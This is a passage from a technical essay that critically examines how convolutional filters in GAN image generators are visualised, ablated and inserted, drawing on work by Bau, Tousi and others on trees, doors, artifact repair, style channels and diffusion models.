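where s is 1 at positions where the segmentation model finds the concept and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over images and positions. Bau and colleagues divide the result by the concept's average in unmodified images so that they can compare rare objects with common ones.

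Suppose, with invented numbers, that trees cover 15% of the pixels in ordinary images, 7% after ablation and 45% after insertion. The ACE is 0.45 − 0.07 = 0.38, or 2.53 after dividing by 0.15. Of this, 0.53 comes from the trees that ablation removes and 2.00 from the trees that insertion adds. Removal can never contribute more than 1, because ablation can't remove more trees than there are. Insertion can contribute far more when an object is rare, up to 99 for doors that cover 1% of the pixels. A high ACE for a rare object may therefore mostly reflect what the filters can add when forced on, rather than what they do in ordinary images.

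### Searching for the filters with the largest effect

There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 filters from 512, too many to test. Bau and colleagues instead give each filter a strength α between 0 and 1 and adjust the strengths by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps that improve a score.

1. Start each α at the filter's IoU with the concept, divided by the highest IoU of any filter. The best-matching filter starts at 1.
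2. Sample images and grid positions. The concept is present at half of these positions. At the other half it is absent, but setting all 512 filters to k would make it appear.
3. For a partial ablation, multiply each activation r by 1 − α. For a partial insertion, replace r with αk + (1 − α)r.
4. Run the later layers on both versions and measure how much more of the concept appears after insertion. Adjust the strengths to increase this difference minus a penalty, λ‖α‖, where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths and λ sets the weight of the penalty.
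5. After the last step, keep the 20 filters with the highest α and set the other strengths to zero.

A penalty of this form mainly shrinks the strengths and leaves most of them nonzero, so it doesn't determine the size of the minimal set it is meant to produce. The researchers chose 20 and use it throughout so that they can compare objects and generators on equal terms.

Starting the search from the filters' IoU scores makes it easier, but the result is harder to interpret because gradient descent may settle near its starting point. If the final set contains many of the best-matching filters, that is only weak evidence that filters that match an object also tend to cause it. Starting all the filters at equal strength would be a better test.

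### Removing trees, windows and furniture

In the PNAS paper's tree experiment, Bau and colleagues rank the filters in layer 4 of a church generator by their IoU with trees, instead of using this search, and ablate the top 20. Over 10,000 images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings and other objects stayed the same, and the images looked about as realistic as before.

If trees depended equally on all 512 filters in the layer and the effects added up, ablating 20 of them, or 4%, would remove about 4% of the tree pixels. The actual effect was about 14 times as large, so these filters have a special role in drawing trees. But nearly half of the tree area survived, so the remaining 492 filters also carry enough information to draw trees.

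Where trees disappeared, walls and windows appeared, as if the trees had been hiding them. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator seems to compute more detail than the final image needs. A weaker explanation that also fits is that the later layers, which run again after the ablation, may compute the wall only then, using the remaining filters and the neighbouring cells. Each cell in layer 4 affects a wide enough area of the output for the neighbours to contribute a lot.

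Pixelwise normalisation may also help the wall to appear. If the tree filters account for three quarters of the summed squares at a position, ablating them before normalisation doubles the remaining activations there after it, including any weak signal for a wall. To find out where the wall comes from, one could ablate the tree filters and also replace the other activations in the tree's region with those from another image. If the same wall still appeared, the information must have come from the surrounding cells.

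For other objects, Bau and colleagues used sets of 20 filters from the ACE search. Ablating these sets in a conference-room generator removed most of the people, curtains and windows across 1,000 images. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were harder to remove from other scenes, and in bedrooms they were as persistent as the tables and chairs in conference rooms.

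Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are hard to remove when they are a standard part of the scenes in the training images. Conference rooms nearly always have chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. This is plausible, but the persistent objects may instead have more matching filters. Every ablated set contains 20 filters, regardless of how many match the object. In the living-room generator, 65 filters in layer 4 match sofas, so ablating 20 would leave 45. Both explanations could be true, since training on images that always contain chairs might produce more chair filters. Ablating the same share of each object's matching filters, instead of the same number, would help separate them.

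In some scenes, ablating the window filters turned windows into similar objects, such as paintings. The segmentation model counts these windows as removed, although a framed rectangle is still on the wall. In these cases, the ablated filters seem to determine whether the rectangle is a window, while the remaining filters are enough to produce the rectangle.

### Adding doors

The door experiments try to add objects rather than remove them. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues set 20 door filters to k at a single cell in layer 4 of a church generator. Their PNAS paper uses the 20 filters with the highest IoU for doors and repeats the insertion at every position in 10,000 images.

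Insertion on a building often produces a door whose size, style and orientation suit the wall. The project page by Bau and colleagues describes the same filters producing a heavy door facing left in a big stone wall and a small curtain door facing right in a hut. Insertion works especially well where a window already exists. It almost never produces a door in the sky or on a tree. Extra door pixels sometimes come from an existing door that has become larger rather than from a new one.

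Given these results, a bright patch on a door shows only that the filter was highly active in a place where the surroundings also allowed a door. The same activation in the sky would not produce a door. At best, we can say that a group of filters draws doors in suitable surroundings.

Bau and colleagues inserted the 20 filters at individual cells and tracked the change through the later layers to see what happens to a failed door. They divided each filter's change by its average absolute activation, so that filters on different scales counted equally, and then averaged over the layer. The change grew through the network and peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, it was larger for insertions near buildings than for those near trees or sky.

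*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of this work, says that later layers can "veto" a door that doesn't fit its surroundings, and lists how the network suppresses the signal as an open question. The measurements don't establish that anything suppresses it. The sky may lack other activations that the door filters need, as when A and B are both necessary in the table above. One could test this by inserting door filters and wall filters together in the sky. If a door appeared, missing activations would be a better explanation than suppression.

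### The insertion level in the PNAS paper

The PNAS paper replaces k with t(u), each filter's own top-1% threshold. So setting twenty door filters to the level where highlighting begins is enough to produce a door on a suitable wall.

This gives the threshold some causal meaning, but it doesn't make 1% a special level. Doors might also appear at half of t(u), and the picture would then fail to highlight some activations strong enough to produce a door. Insertions at a quarter, a half and the whole of t(u) would show how the effect grows with activation strength.

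The threshold is also more practical than k, because it can be computed without knowing where the doors are. The segmentation model still affects the experiment, since it determines which 20 filters have the highest IoU for doors.

### Choosing filters by their pictures or by their effect

A fixed 1% threshold gives every filter the same total bright area, so ranking filters by IoU for one concept is the same as ranking them by how much of that area lies on the concept. The 20 filters in the PNAS tree experiment are therefore the ones whose bright regions contain the most tree, which makes the experiment a fairly direct test of the pictures. Someone could pick these filters from their pictures, switch them off and expect about half of the tree area to vanish.

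In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues compare this kind of ranking with the ACE search for trees. They ablate larger and larger sets from each ranking and plot the effect. The search has an advantage because it selects filters for their effect. Any lead it has over the IoU ranking measures how far the pictures mislead as a guide to causes. A lead could arise because some filters match trees without helping to draw them, or because others help to draw them without matching them well. (The IoU ranking in that paper uses a separate threshold for each concept, so its top 20 may differ from those of the 1% rule.)

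The ACE ranking is the natural choice for editing images, but the 53.3% from the IoU ranking is better evidence of how far to trust the pictures, because those filters were chosen only by where they were active. This result supports using highlighted regions to shortlist filters, though it does not show that every filter on the list contributes.

The classifier in the PNAS paper gives some further support for a link between matching and causing. Bau and colleagues removed each filter separately and recorded how much the accuracy fell for each type of scene. Filters that were among the four most important for many types of scene also tended to have higher IoU scores. Removing the 20 most important filters for "ski resort" lowered the accuracy for that class from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, but removing the other 492 instead lowered it only to 77.7%. Removing all the other filters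 is hard to test on a generator, because ablating 492 of 512 filters would probably destroy the church along with everything around the trees.

### What a set shows about one filter

Removing 20 filters in the tree experiment eliminated 53.3% of the tree pixels, an average of 2.7 percentage points per filter. The average doesn't show how much each filter contributed. One filter might account for nearly all of the loss, all 20 might contribute equally, or the trees might remain until most of the filters are removed.

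Ablating larger and larger sets of filters doesn't settle whether a given filter causes an object, because a filter's apparent contribution depends on which filters were ablated before it. In the example where either A or B is enough to draw a lamp, whichever is ablated second looks responsible. Dixit and colleagues avoid this problem in their face generator by averaging each filter's contribution over many combinations, but this takes many more runs.

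Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, measured single filters in another way. They generate two random images, copy one filter's whole feature map from the second into the first and run the remaining layers. Then they record the absolute change at each pixel and average it over many pairs:

influence map = E | hybrid image − original image |

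Smoothing a map of the filter's effect on the image and keeping the pixels above the map's 75th percentile gives a region that looks much like the usual highlighted one. But it marks where the filter has its largest effect instead of where it is most active. Comparing the two regions for each filter would directly test whether the usual region also marks where the effect is largest.

In face generators, some of these maps covered the eyes and mouth, others covered the hair or the background, and some spread over several of these areas. Besserve and colleagues argue that individual filters may be too small a unit because their activations can be closely tied, so they group filters with similar influence maps.

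In a larger face generator called BEGAN, the change became noticeable only when the researchers replaced filters from the same group in two successive layers. They suspect this is because BEGAN has more layers. Other filters probably carry the same information, so the next layer can restore what was replaced. If an object remains after filters are ablated in one layer, that is therefore only weak evidence that those filters have no role in producing it. This may be why chairs remain in conference rooms after ablation.

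### Is zero the right value for "off"?

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that replacing an activation can change the output. "Deletion" removes the information that the activation carried. "Spoofing" adds false information, because later layers treat the new value as a signal. Zeroing a tree filter might remove the evidence for a tree, but zero might also resemble the filter's usual activation in the sky and so signal sky to later layers. Only deletion measures what the filter contributed. Li and Janson list the PNAS paper among the studies that replace activations with zero.

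The main alternatives use other replacement values:

| Method | Replacement value | Possible problem with a tree filter |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Zero may be far from the filter's usual values |
| Mean ablation | The filter's average over many images | The average may add a weak tree signal everywhere |
| Resample ablation | The filter's value on another random image | The other image may contain a tree |
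| Optimal ablation | The constant that damages the output least | It requires a search and a measure of damage |

Li and Janson compared these methods on GPT-2 small, a language model, in a task where it completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation increased error by only 11.1% as much as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. All three methods replace the component's output with a constant, which removes all its information about the input, so they attribute the excess error under zero and mean ablation to spoofing. Their components were attention heads and larger blocks, not convolutional filters, so these percentages can't be used to correct the 53.3% for trees, but they do show that the choice of replacement value can have a very large effect on the measured error.

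Whether zero is a suitable ablation value for a tree filter depends on the filter's usual activations. Suppose trees cover 20% of the positions, and the filter is at 10 on trees and 0 elsewhere. Zero is a natural "off" value here, whereas mean ablation would set the filter to 2 and so raise the activation everywhere outside the trees. If the filter is at 12 on trees and 8 elsewhere, the mean is 8.8 and zero is well outside the filter's usual range. The 1,000 feature maps recorded for the picture are enough to check which case applies.

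ACE is also defined unevenly, because its "on" value is the filter's mean where the concept is present, while its "off" value is always zero. Setting "off" to the filter's mean where the concept is absent would be more consistent.

Research on language models supports caution about zero ablation but doesn't identify one best replacement. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and resample ablation because they keep activations closer to their usual values, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero arbitrary. But in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero, mean and counterfactual ablation, which takes the value from a matched input. With all three methods,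 ablating the neurons selected for one kind of task harmed that task more than ablating neurons selected for other kinds. If generators behave similarly, a different baseline would probably change the size of the tree effect rather than eliminate it.

### Unusual combinations of activations

Even if each forced value is common for its own filter, the later layers may never otherwise receive those values together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a circle of radius 1, which includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

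In Progressive GANs, pixelwise normalisation makes the squared activations at each position average 1. Ablating active filters after this step lowers the average, so the next layer receives a combination of activations that it never receives in ordinary use. Ablating them before the step makes the other filters' activations stronger instead.

Unusual combinations aren't always a problem, because the later layers may ignore the difference. But Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which an intervention gives the expected answer through a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Similarly, an inserted door could appear through a route that the generator doesn't use for ordinary doors. Besserve and colleagues warn that forcing a large value may also push later neurons to their limits.

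The realistic images in the PNAS paper are evidence against gross disruption, but they can't rule out such a route. Ablation is a useful check, because if switching off the same 20 filters removes doors that the generator drew on its own, then ordinary doors depend on those filters too. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in different contexts, which the door experiment does by trying every position. They also recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations from their natural range. For the door filters, one could count how often all 20 are near their thresholds at the same position in ordinary images.

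### One segmentation model for names and effects

The segmentation model that matches filters with trees also counts the tree pixels before and after ablation. Some of its errors cancel, so if it finds 80% of the tree pixels in both sets of images, the percentage drop is still correct. But if ablation leaves faded trees that the model no longer recognises, the measured drop will be larger than the real one.

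The ACE search is more exposed to this problem than the IoU ranking because it uses gradient descent to adjust the strengths to change the segmentation model's output. The search can therefore favour filters that cause segmentation errors as well as filters that produce trees.

To make the filter names more reliable, Bau and colleagues excluded filters that are most active on unrealistic images and asked people to check the names. Neither step tests whether the count of removed pixels is accurate. To test that, people could mark the trees in a few hundred pairs of images from before and after the ablation, without being told which is which. Using a second segmentation model with different training data would take less work, but it might share some of the first model's errors.

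## Do the pictures help to find and remove faulty filters?

A viewer can use the pictures to pick out a group of filters whose removal makes flawed images look better. The pictures are a weaker guide to which individual filters in the group matter, and removing the filters most active on a flaw does not always remove the flaw.

An artifact is a visible flaw in a generated image, such as a stain in the sky, a see-through church or hair that merges into the background. Artifacts are common in older generators. Tousi and colleagues labelled images from three Progressive GANs by hand and found artifacts in 17% of the churches, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms.

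### Flagging filters by eye

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten top-activating images for each of the 512 filters in layer 4 and flagged 20 filters whose images had noticeable artifacts. The inspection typically took ten minutes, or little more than a second per filter. They then ablated the 20 filters together.

The FID between the generated images and 50,000 real ones fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random filters instead left it at 43.17. Bau and colleagues also collected 20,000 judgements from online workers on whether the modified image looked more realistic than the original. The workers preferred the modified image in 72.4% of comparisons. With random filters they preferred it in 49.9%, as one would expect if the ablation made no visible difference.

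In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau and colleagues give different values for this test. FID falls from 52.87 to 32.11, and workers prefer the repaired image 79.0% of the time. They don't explain the difference, but the relative fall in FID is similar (39% here, against 37%).

### Which images the test used

Bau and colleagues computed FID on 10,000 images chosen because they strongly activate the flagged filters. The improvement therefore applies to images likely to contain these artifacts, and the average image would probably gain much less. Bau and colleagues also write that their simple change beats state-of-the-art generators, but these figures can't support that claim because researchers normally report FID for random samples.

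Because the images were chosen this way, ablation could also lower the FID without repairing anything. Suppose the 20 filters had drawn perfectly good trees. The 10,000 images that activated them most would contain far more trees than the real photographs do, which would raise the FID. Ablating the filters would remove many of those trees and lower the FID again. Ablating random filters would not, so the random control doesn't rule this out. A better control would be to ablate 20 ordinary filters in the images that most activate them.

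The preference test avoids this problem because each worker judged only which of two versions of an image looked more realistic. The 72.4% is therefore better evidence of a repair than the fall in FID, although it too seems to come from images selected for their artifacts.

### Replacing the viewer with a score

Bau and colleagues also automated the search. They scored each filter by the FID of its 10,000 top-activating images, a score they also use to protect the segmentation model. The 20 filters with the highest FID include ten of the 20 that the viewer had flagged. Two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one filter on average.

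| Filters ablated in layer 4 | FID afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 random filters | 43.17 |
| 20 flagged by eye | 27.14 |
| 20 with the highest FID | 27.6 |
| All 30 on either list | 26.1 |

Removing the filters on either list repairs the images almost equally well, even though the lists share only half their filters. If the effects simply add up, the ten shared filters account for 14.5 of the 17.1 points that the full set of 30 removes, the ten flagged only by eye for 1.5, and the ten found only by the score for 1.0. In that case, half of the viewer's choices made little difference. But several filters may contribute to the same artifact, so that removing any large enough subset of them is sufficient. Ablating only the ten shared filters would help to decide between these explanations.

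The automatic score uses a filter's activations only to choose which images to examine. It doesn't use the highlighted regions, yet it does about as well as the viewer. The viewer may therefore succeed more because of which images are shown than because of the highlighting. One could test this by showing some viewers the ten images with highlighted regions and others the same images without them.

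The score can also be wrong in ways that a viewer would notice. In layer 6 of a church generator, Tousi and colleagues found that filter 134 had the fifth-highest FID of 512 filters, yet its top-activating images looked natural. This may be because FID compares whole sets of images, so a set can score badly because its images are alike in some harmless way.

For other filters, looking at the images isn't enough to tell whether the filter is faulty either. Tousi and colleagues averaged the feature maps of each filter's top images and ran the remaining layers on the average to make a representative image. Some filters had top images with a clear theme, but others had top images with no common theme and a blurred representative image. When the top images have no common theme, an artifact in a few of them could easily come from another filter that was active at the same time.

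### Matching filters to the flawed area

Tousi and colleagues built a different score, which does depend on where a filter is active:

1. Label 2,000 generated images by hand as normal or containing an artifact.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish normal generated images, images with artifacts and real photographs.
3. For each image with an artifact, compute a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the classifier's decision, using a method called Grad-CAM. Treat this as the outline of the artifact.
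4. Threshold each filter's feature map at its top 0.5% and compute the IoU with that outline.
5. Average the IoU over the images with artifacts. The result is the filter's defective score.

Because the average gives every image equal weight, the score favours common artifacts. If a filter has an IoU of 0.60 with a flaw that appears in 5% of the images, and 0 elsewhere, its score is 0.03. A filter with an IoU of only 0.05 in every image ranks higher.

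In the examples Tousi and colleagues show, ablating the 20 filters with the highest defective scores in layer 6 barely changed normal images. This ablation removed a shadow-like artifact more cleanly than ablating the 20 filters with the highest FID. But a hole in a church wall and an unnatural texture remained after both ablations.

Several filters produced the texture, and neither list of 20 contained all of them. Tousi and colleagues then grouped filters by their representative images and picked out 15 related to the texture. Ablating those 15 removed it. In this example, choosing filters by looking at their pictures worked better than choosing them by either score.

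Removing more filters does not reliably solve the problem. As Tousi and colleagues ablated more filters, a stain in the corner of one image shrank, but the trees and the church deteriorated too. FID rose steeply across their three generators when they ablated too many. A filter whose top 0.5% of activations match an artifact may also help to draw ordinary objects at lower activations, and ablation removes both contributions.

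### Turning filters down in several layers

To limit this damage, Tousi and colleagues reduce activations gradually instead of setting them all to zero. Their sequential correction starts in layer 1 and selects the 20% of filters with the highest defective scores. It multiplies each of their activations by

λ(1 − d)

where d is the defective score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.9. A filter with a d of 1 is switched off, and one with a d of 0.5 keeps 45% of its activation. The next layer receives the adjusted feature maps, and the procedure repeats through layer 6. With 512 filters per layer, it changes about 600 filters altogether.

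The table gives the FID of 1,000 images with artifacts after each kind of correction.

| Correction | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random filters | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Filters with the highest FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Filters with the highest defective score | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
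| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

On all three generators, choosing filters by where they are active works better than choosing them by FID. On faces, removing the filters with the highest FID is worse than doing nothing, and even worse than removing filters at random. Sequential correction closes 94% of the gap between flawed and normal images for churches, 64% for bedrooms and only 23% for faces.

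Human raters gave a different ranking. For each generator, they judged whether each of 500 corrected images was now normal and compared it with the original.

| Generator | Now judged normal | Judged improved |
|---|---|---|
| Churches | 54.5% | 86.1% |
| Faces | 53.0% | 96.0% |
| Bedrooms | 46.8% | 95.5% |

FID is a poor substitute for checking whether a particular artifact has gone. The corrected church images come close to normal images in FID, yet raters still saw artifacts in almost half of them. The corrected faces hardly improve in FID, but raters judged nearly all of them improved. The ratings also have a weakness, because Tousi and colleagues report no ratings for random ablation, a control that Bau and colleagues included in their preference test.

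Some repairs also removed things that were not faulty. In several faces, glasses or sunglasses disappeared when the repair was meant to fix the background. Tousi and colleagues suspect that their classifier had learned undesirable features. If it treated glasses as a sign of an artifact, its heatmaps would cover them, and filters that draw glasses correctly would get high defective scores.

The choice of filters matters as much as the gradual reduction. In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) applied the same kind of correction through layer 4, but selected filters without heatmaps or labels by looking for those that activate only for a small range of input vectors. On Progressive GAN bedrooms and churches, the corrected images scored slightly lower for realism than the flawed originals (1.002 against 1.017 for bedrooms). Realism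 improved clearly on faces and on three of four StyleGAN2 generators, but hardly at all on the fourth, which generates horses.

### Repairs that remove variety

These methods can fail to distinguish an artifact from an unusual but legitimate detail. In *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) ablated individual cells of feature maps instead of whole filters. They chose cells with a positive activation in at most 30% of images, which requires no pictures of the filters and no labels. For 1,300 flawed StyleGAN2 faces, ablating these cells in three early layers lowered the FID from 48.9 to 29.6.

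But the label "artifact" in that test covered objects resembling hats, hands and microphones as well as distorted faces. Images with many of these rarely active cells were less realistic on average but more varied. Their recall, the share of real images that the generated set covers, was 0.48, compared with 0.22 for images with few such cells. Removing the cells may therefore make faces look better partly by making them more ordinary.

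In the same experiment, random ablation across all three layers raised FID from 48.9 to 178.0, but ablating a random 30% of the active cells in the earliest layer lowered it to 43.5. A modest fall in FID is therefore weak evidence that the ablated cells were the source of an artifact, unless ablating random cells produces no similar fall.

### When the most active filter is not the source

Highlighting a filter's most active region would correctly locate the droplet-like blobs in StyleGAN images, but ablating that filter does not remove them. In *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, Tan, Wen and Yang (2021) ablated the filter most active at the blob in an 8×8 layer, and the blob moved to another part of the image. When they ablated the filter most active at the new location, it moved again. In a 128×128 layer, ablating the most active filters changed the blob's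 colour or texture but left it in place.

Tan and colleagues argue that the random noise StyleGAN adds after each convolution starts the blobs and that normalisation amplifies them. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the blobs still appeared when they ran these ablations on a generator trained without it. Whatever the cause, the filter influences where the blob appears, but removing the filter doesn't fix the fault.

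Watermarks are a more successful case. A StyleGAN2 church generator sometimes draws text like the watermarks on stock photographs. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) marked this text in ten images, found the 60 filters whose activations correlated most with the marked areas, and counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
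|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 filters ablated | 0 | 6 |
| 60 filters ablated | 0 | 4 |
| Small change to one layer's weights | 0 | 0 |

Ablating 30 filters removed 84 of the 90 watermarks. This is strong evidence that matching filters to a flaw by position can find ones that help cause it, because the researchers counted actual watermarks in images they had not chosen for high activations. Ablating another 30 removed only two more watermarks and began to distort the churches. The matching therefore missed some filters that were at least partly responsible for the remaining text, and included some that were also needed for the buildings.

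## Is the single filter the right thing to visualise, in older and newer generators?

A single filter in a GAN is usually a better choice than an arbitrary mixture of filters, but it rarely covers a whole concept. In the generators described above, 31 filters in one layer match tables and 65 filters in another match sofas. One filter can also match several unrelated things, so its picture may show part of one concept or parts of several.

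At each position, layer 5 of the kitchen generator produces a vector of 512 activations, one per filter. Each filter is one axis of this 512-dimensional space, and a weighted sum of filters is another direction in it. A weighted sum also has a value at every position, so one can threshold it at its top 1% and highlight the resulting regions, just as for a single filter.

### The same image with different pictures

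Suppose the next layer uses two filters, A and B, only through the sum 3A + B. If we replace them with the mixtures C = A + B and D = A − B, and change the next layer's weights so that it computes 2C + D, the result is the same at every position, because 2(A + B) + (A − B) = 3A + B.

| Cell shows | A | B | C | D | 3A + B | 2C + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
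| Window | 2 | 10 | 12 | −8 | 16 | 16 |
| Lamp in front of a window | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the threshold leaves only the highest cell bright, A highlights the lamp and B the window. C highlights the lamp in front of the window, and D highlights the lamp. After the replacement, no picture highlights the plain window, although the generated image hasn't changed.

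The same works for a whole layer. If r is the vector at one position, Q is any invertible mixing matrix and W holds the next layer's weights for one offset, then

(W Q⁻¹)(Q r) = W r

Pixelwise normalisation doesn't prevent this if Q is a rotation, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared activations unchanged. Exactly the same output can therefore come from many generators, each with a different set of 512 pictures.

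The effect of ablation also depends on which axes are used to divide up the layer. In the lamp cell, setting A to zero lowers the next layer's value from 32 to 2, but setting C to zero lowers it only to 8. A measured effect is therefore specific to the filter or mixture that was set to zero.

### Why the filter axes still matter

In the *Network Dissection* experiment mentioned earlier, random mixtures of a classifier's 256 last-layer filters matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the filters themselves. Bau and colleagues made the mixtures by rotating the layer's axes, and smaller rotations had smaller effects. The rotations didn't have to change the network's accuracy, because the next layer could undo them.

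This is good evidence that the filter axes aren't arbitrary, but a random rotation is a weak baseline. Each new axis mixes all 256 filters, typically with a weight of about 1/16 each. The experiment doesn't compare filters with well-chosen combinations, such as the weighted combinations in *Net2Vec* that outlined dogs and aeroplanes better than the best single filters.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for the result. A network applies its nonlinear function to each filter separately. Suppose the sums for A and B are 5 and −5, and the function shrinks negative values to a fifth. The activations are then 5 and −1, and mixing them gives C = 4 and D = 6. Mixing the sums first and then applying the function gives 0 and 10 instead.

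Godfrey and colleagues prove that if filters are mixed before the nonlinear function, a later linear step can compensate on all inputs only if the mixing does no more than reorder the filters and multiply each by a positive number. This holds for the ReLU and for the leaky ReLU in the kitchen generator. The nonlinear function therefore treats the filter axes differently from other directions, which may lead training to place useful distinctions along them.

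They tested this idea by repeating the rotation experiment on three classifiers. The share of interpretable units fell with rotation in a normal ResNet-50, stayed constant in a version without the ReLU at the end of each block of layers, and rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinear function at that point. Both networks without the function had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so part of the contrast could be because there was less room for a fall.

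In another experiment, Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small classifier to the later layers of another, trained from different starting weights. When the join could only reorder and rescale filters, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tried. With an unrestricted linear join, accuracy barely fell. Many filters therefore seem to have rough counterparts in a separately trained network, but some information is distributed differently.

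These experiments used classifiers. One could test the kitchen generator in the same way by rotating the 512 feature maps of layer 5, undoing the rotation in layer 6 and repeating the dissection. If the number of matched concepts fell sharply, the case for looking at single filters in that generator would be much stronger.

### Whole activation vectors

*Visualize and Paint GAN Activations* (Herdt and Maass, 2024) visualises all filters at one position instead of one filter at every position. The method generates an image, copies the activation vector from a random cell of a middle layer, and writes it into every cell of that layer. Running the remaining layers then shows what this vector generates.

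Some vectors, which Herdt and Maass call tileable, produce a natural-looking texture such as fur. A vector taken from an eye instead gave one long, stretched eye at the top of the image and fur everywhere else. Herdt and Maass write such vectors into small blocks of 2×2 or 3×3 cells and keep the original activations between the blocks, which produces a grid of separate eyes.

To sort the two types automatically, they took vectors from 2,048 images, made both pictures for each, and compared the pictures inside the blocks using a classifier's internal activations. If the two pictures are similar, the vector is probably tileable.

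The stretched eye is odd because every cell in the layer held the same vector, so the difference between the top of the image and the rest must have come from something added later, such as padding or noise. A picture made from a single vector can therefore contain positional information that didn't come from the vector.

Herdt and Maass also paint with these vectors, replacing only the cells where they want a structure to appear. They report that this works in any context, whereas the door filters of Bau and colleagues almost never produced a door in the sky. Their claim is plausible because replacing all the filter activations in a cell also removes those that encoded the sky there. Their main painting example uses a generator of tissue images, and they don't report how often painting succeeds. In StyleGAN2, the result also depends on style settings that enter after the painted layer.

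The method needs no threshold, heatmap or top-activating images, so it avoids the problems of choosing them. Its weakness is closer to that of insertion experiments, because a layer with the same vector in every cell is far from anything the generator normally produces. It also doesn't identify which filters in the vector produce the eye.

### Style channels in StyleGAN2

For each image, StyleGAN2 computes one number per feature map and uses these numbers to rescale its convolution weights. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) call them style channels in *StyleSpace Analysis* and study the effect of changing one at a time. A generator of 1024×1024-pixel faces has 6,048 of these channels, plus 3,040 that affect only the conversion to colour.

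A style channel keeps the filter as the unit of analysis but changes what the heatmap measures. Wu and colleagues compute the gradient of the image with respect to the channel, which estimates how much each part of the image would change if the number changed slightly. They compare this map with the regions found by a segmentation model:

overlap = |G ∩ M| / |M|²

M is the region of a concept, such as hair, and G is the same number of cells, those with the largest gradients. Matching the sizes removes the limit that a fixed 1% region places on large concepts, but the square in the denominator strongly favours small concepts. A perfect match with 400 cells of hair scores 1/400, while matching only one of an earring's four cells scores 1/16, which is 25 times as much.

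Wu and colleagues applied this to 1,000 randomly generated images per generator. They called a channel locally active if the same concept had the highest overlap in most images and no other concept did so more than half as often.

| Generator | Style channels for feature maps | Locally active |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (31%) |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15%) |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (8%) |

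The high share for faces may partly reflect alignment, since a channel that always activates near the top of the image would consistently overlap with hair. Changing the channels gives better evidence about what they do. For each region of the face, Wu and colleagues judged that between four and ten of the ten most localised channels controlled something meaningful, such as the shape of an ear or the presence of an earring.

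They also started from attributes and looked for channels. For each of 26 attributes, they took 1,000 faces that clearly had it, ranked the channels by how consistently their values differed from the average, and examined the top 30. For 16 of the attributes, including grey hair, they found a channel that controlled the attribute on its own. In 14 of these cases, the top-ranked channel did so. They found none for broader attributes such as "young" or "chubby".

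Single filters look more useful in these results than in the door and tree experiments, which switched 20 filters together. But changing the hair colour of an existing face may require less coordination between filters than adding a door to a wall. A style channel also scales a whole feature map, so changing one can't show what a single bright cell does.

This approach doesn't rely on top-activating images, and its heatmaps show estimated effects instead of activations. It still depends on the segmentation model, and a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. A channel could have a weak, local effect when turned up slightly and a much wider one when turned up further.

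### What changes in a diffusion model

Many newer image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and run the same network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. A filter therefore has a separate feature map at every denoising step, and making a top-1% picture requires several decisions that aren't needed for a GAN.

One choice is which steps to include when computing the threshold. Suppose generation takes 50 steps, and the top 1% of a filter's activations all occur in the first five. A single threshold for all steps would highlight 10% of the area in those five steps and nothing in the other 45. A separate threshold for each step would highlight 1% every time, even when the filter had nothing recognisable to match.

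In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) found that activations in the layer they studied in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, differ mainly in scale after the first 10 to 15 of 50 steps. With a single threshold for all steps, those with a larger scale would therefore supply most of the top 1%. Dividing a filter's activations by their standard deviation at each step before pooling them would reduce this problem and still let some steps have more bright area than others.

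Text-to-image models often run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and combine the results. This gives two feature maps per step. Yeung and colleagues record the one from the run with the prompt, which is sensible for studying the prompt's effect, but a caption should say which run the map comes from.

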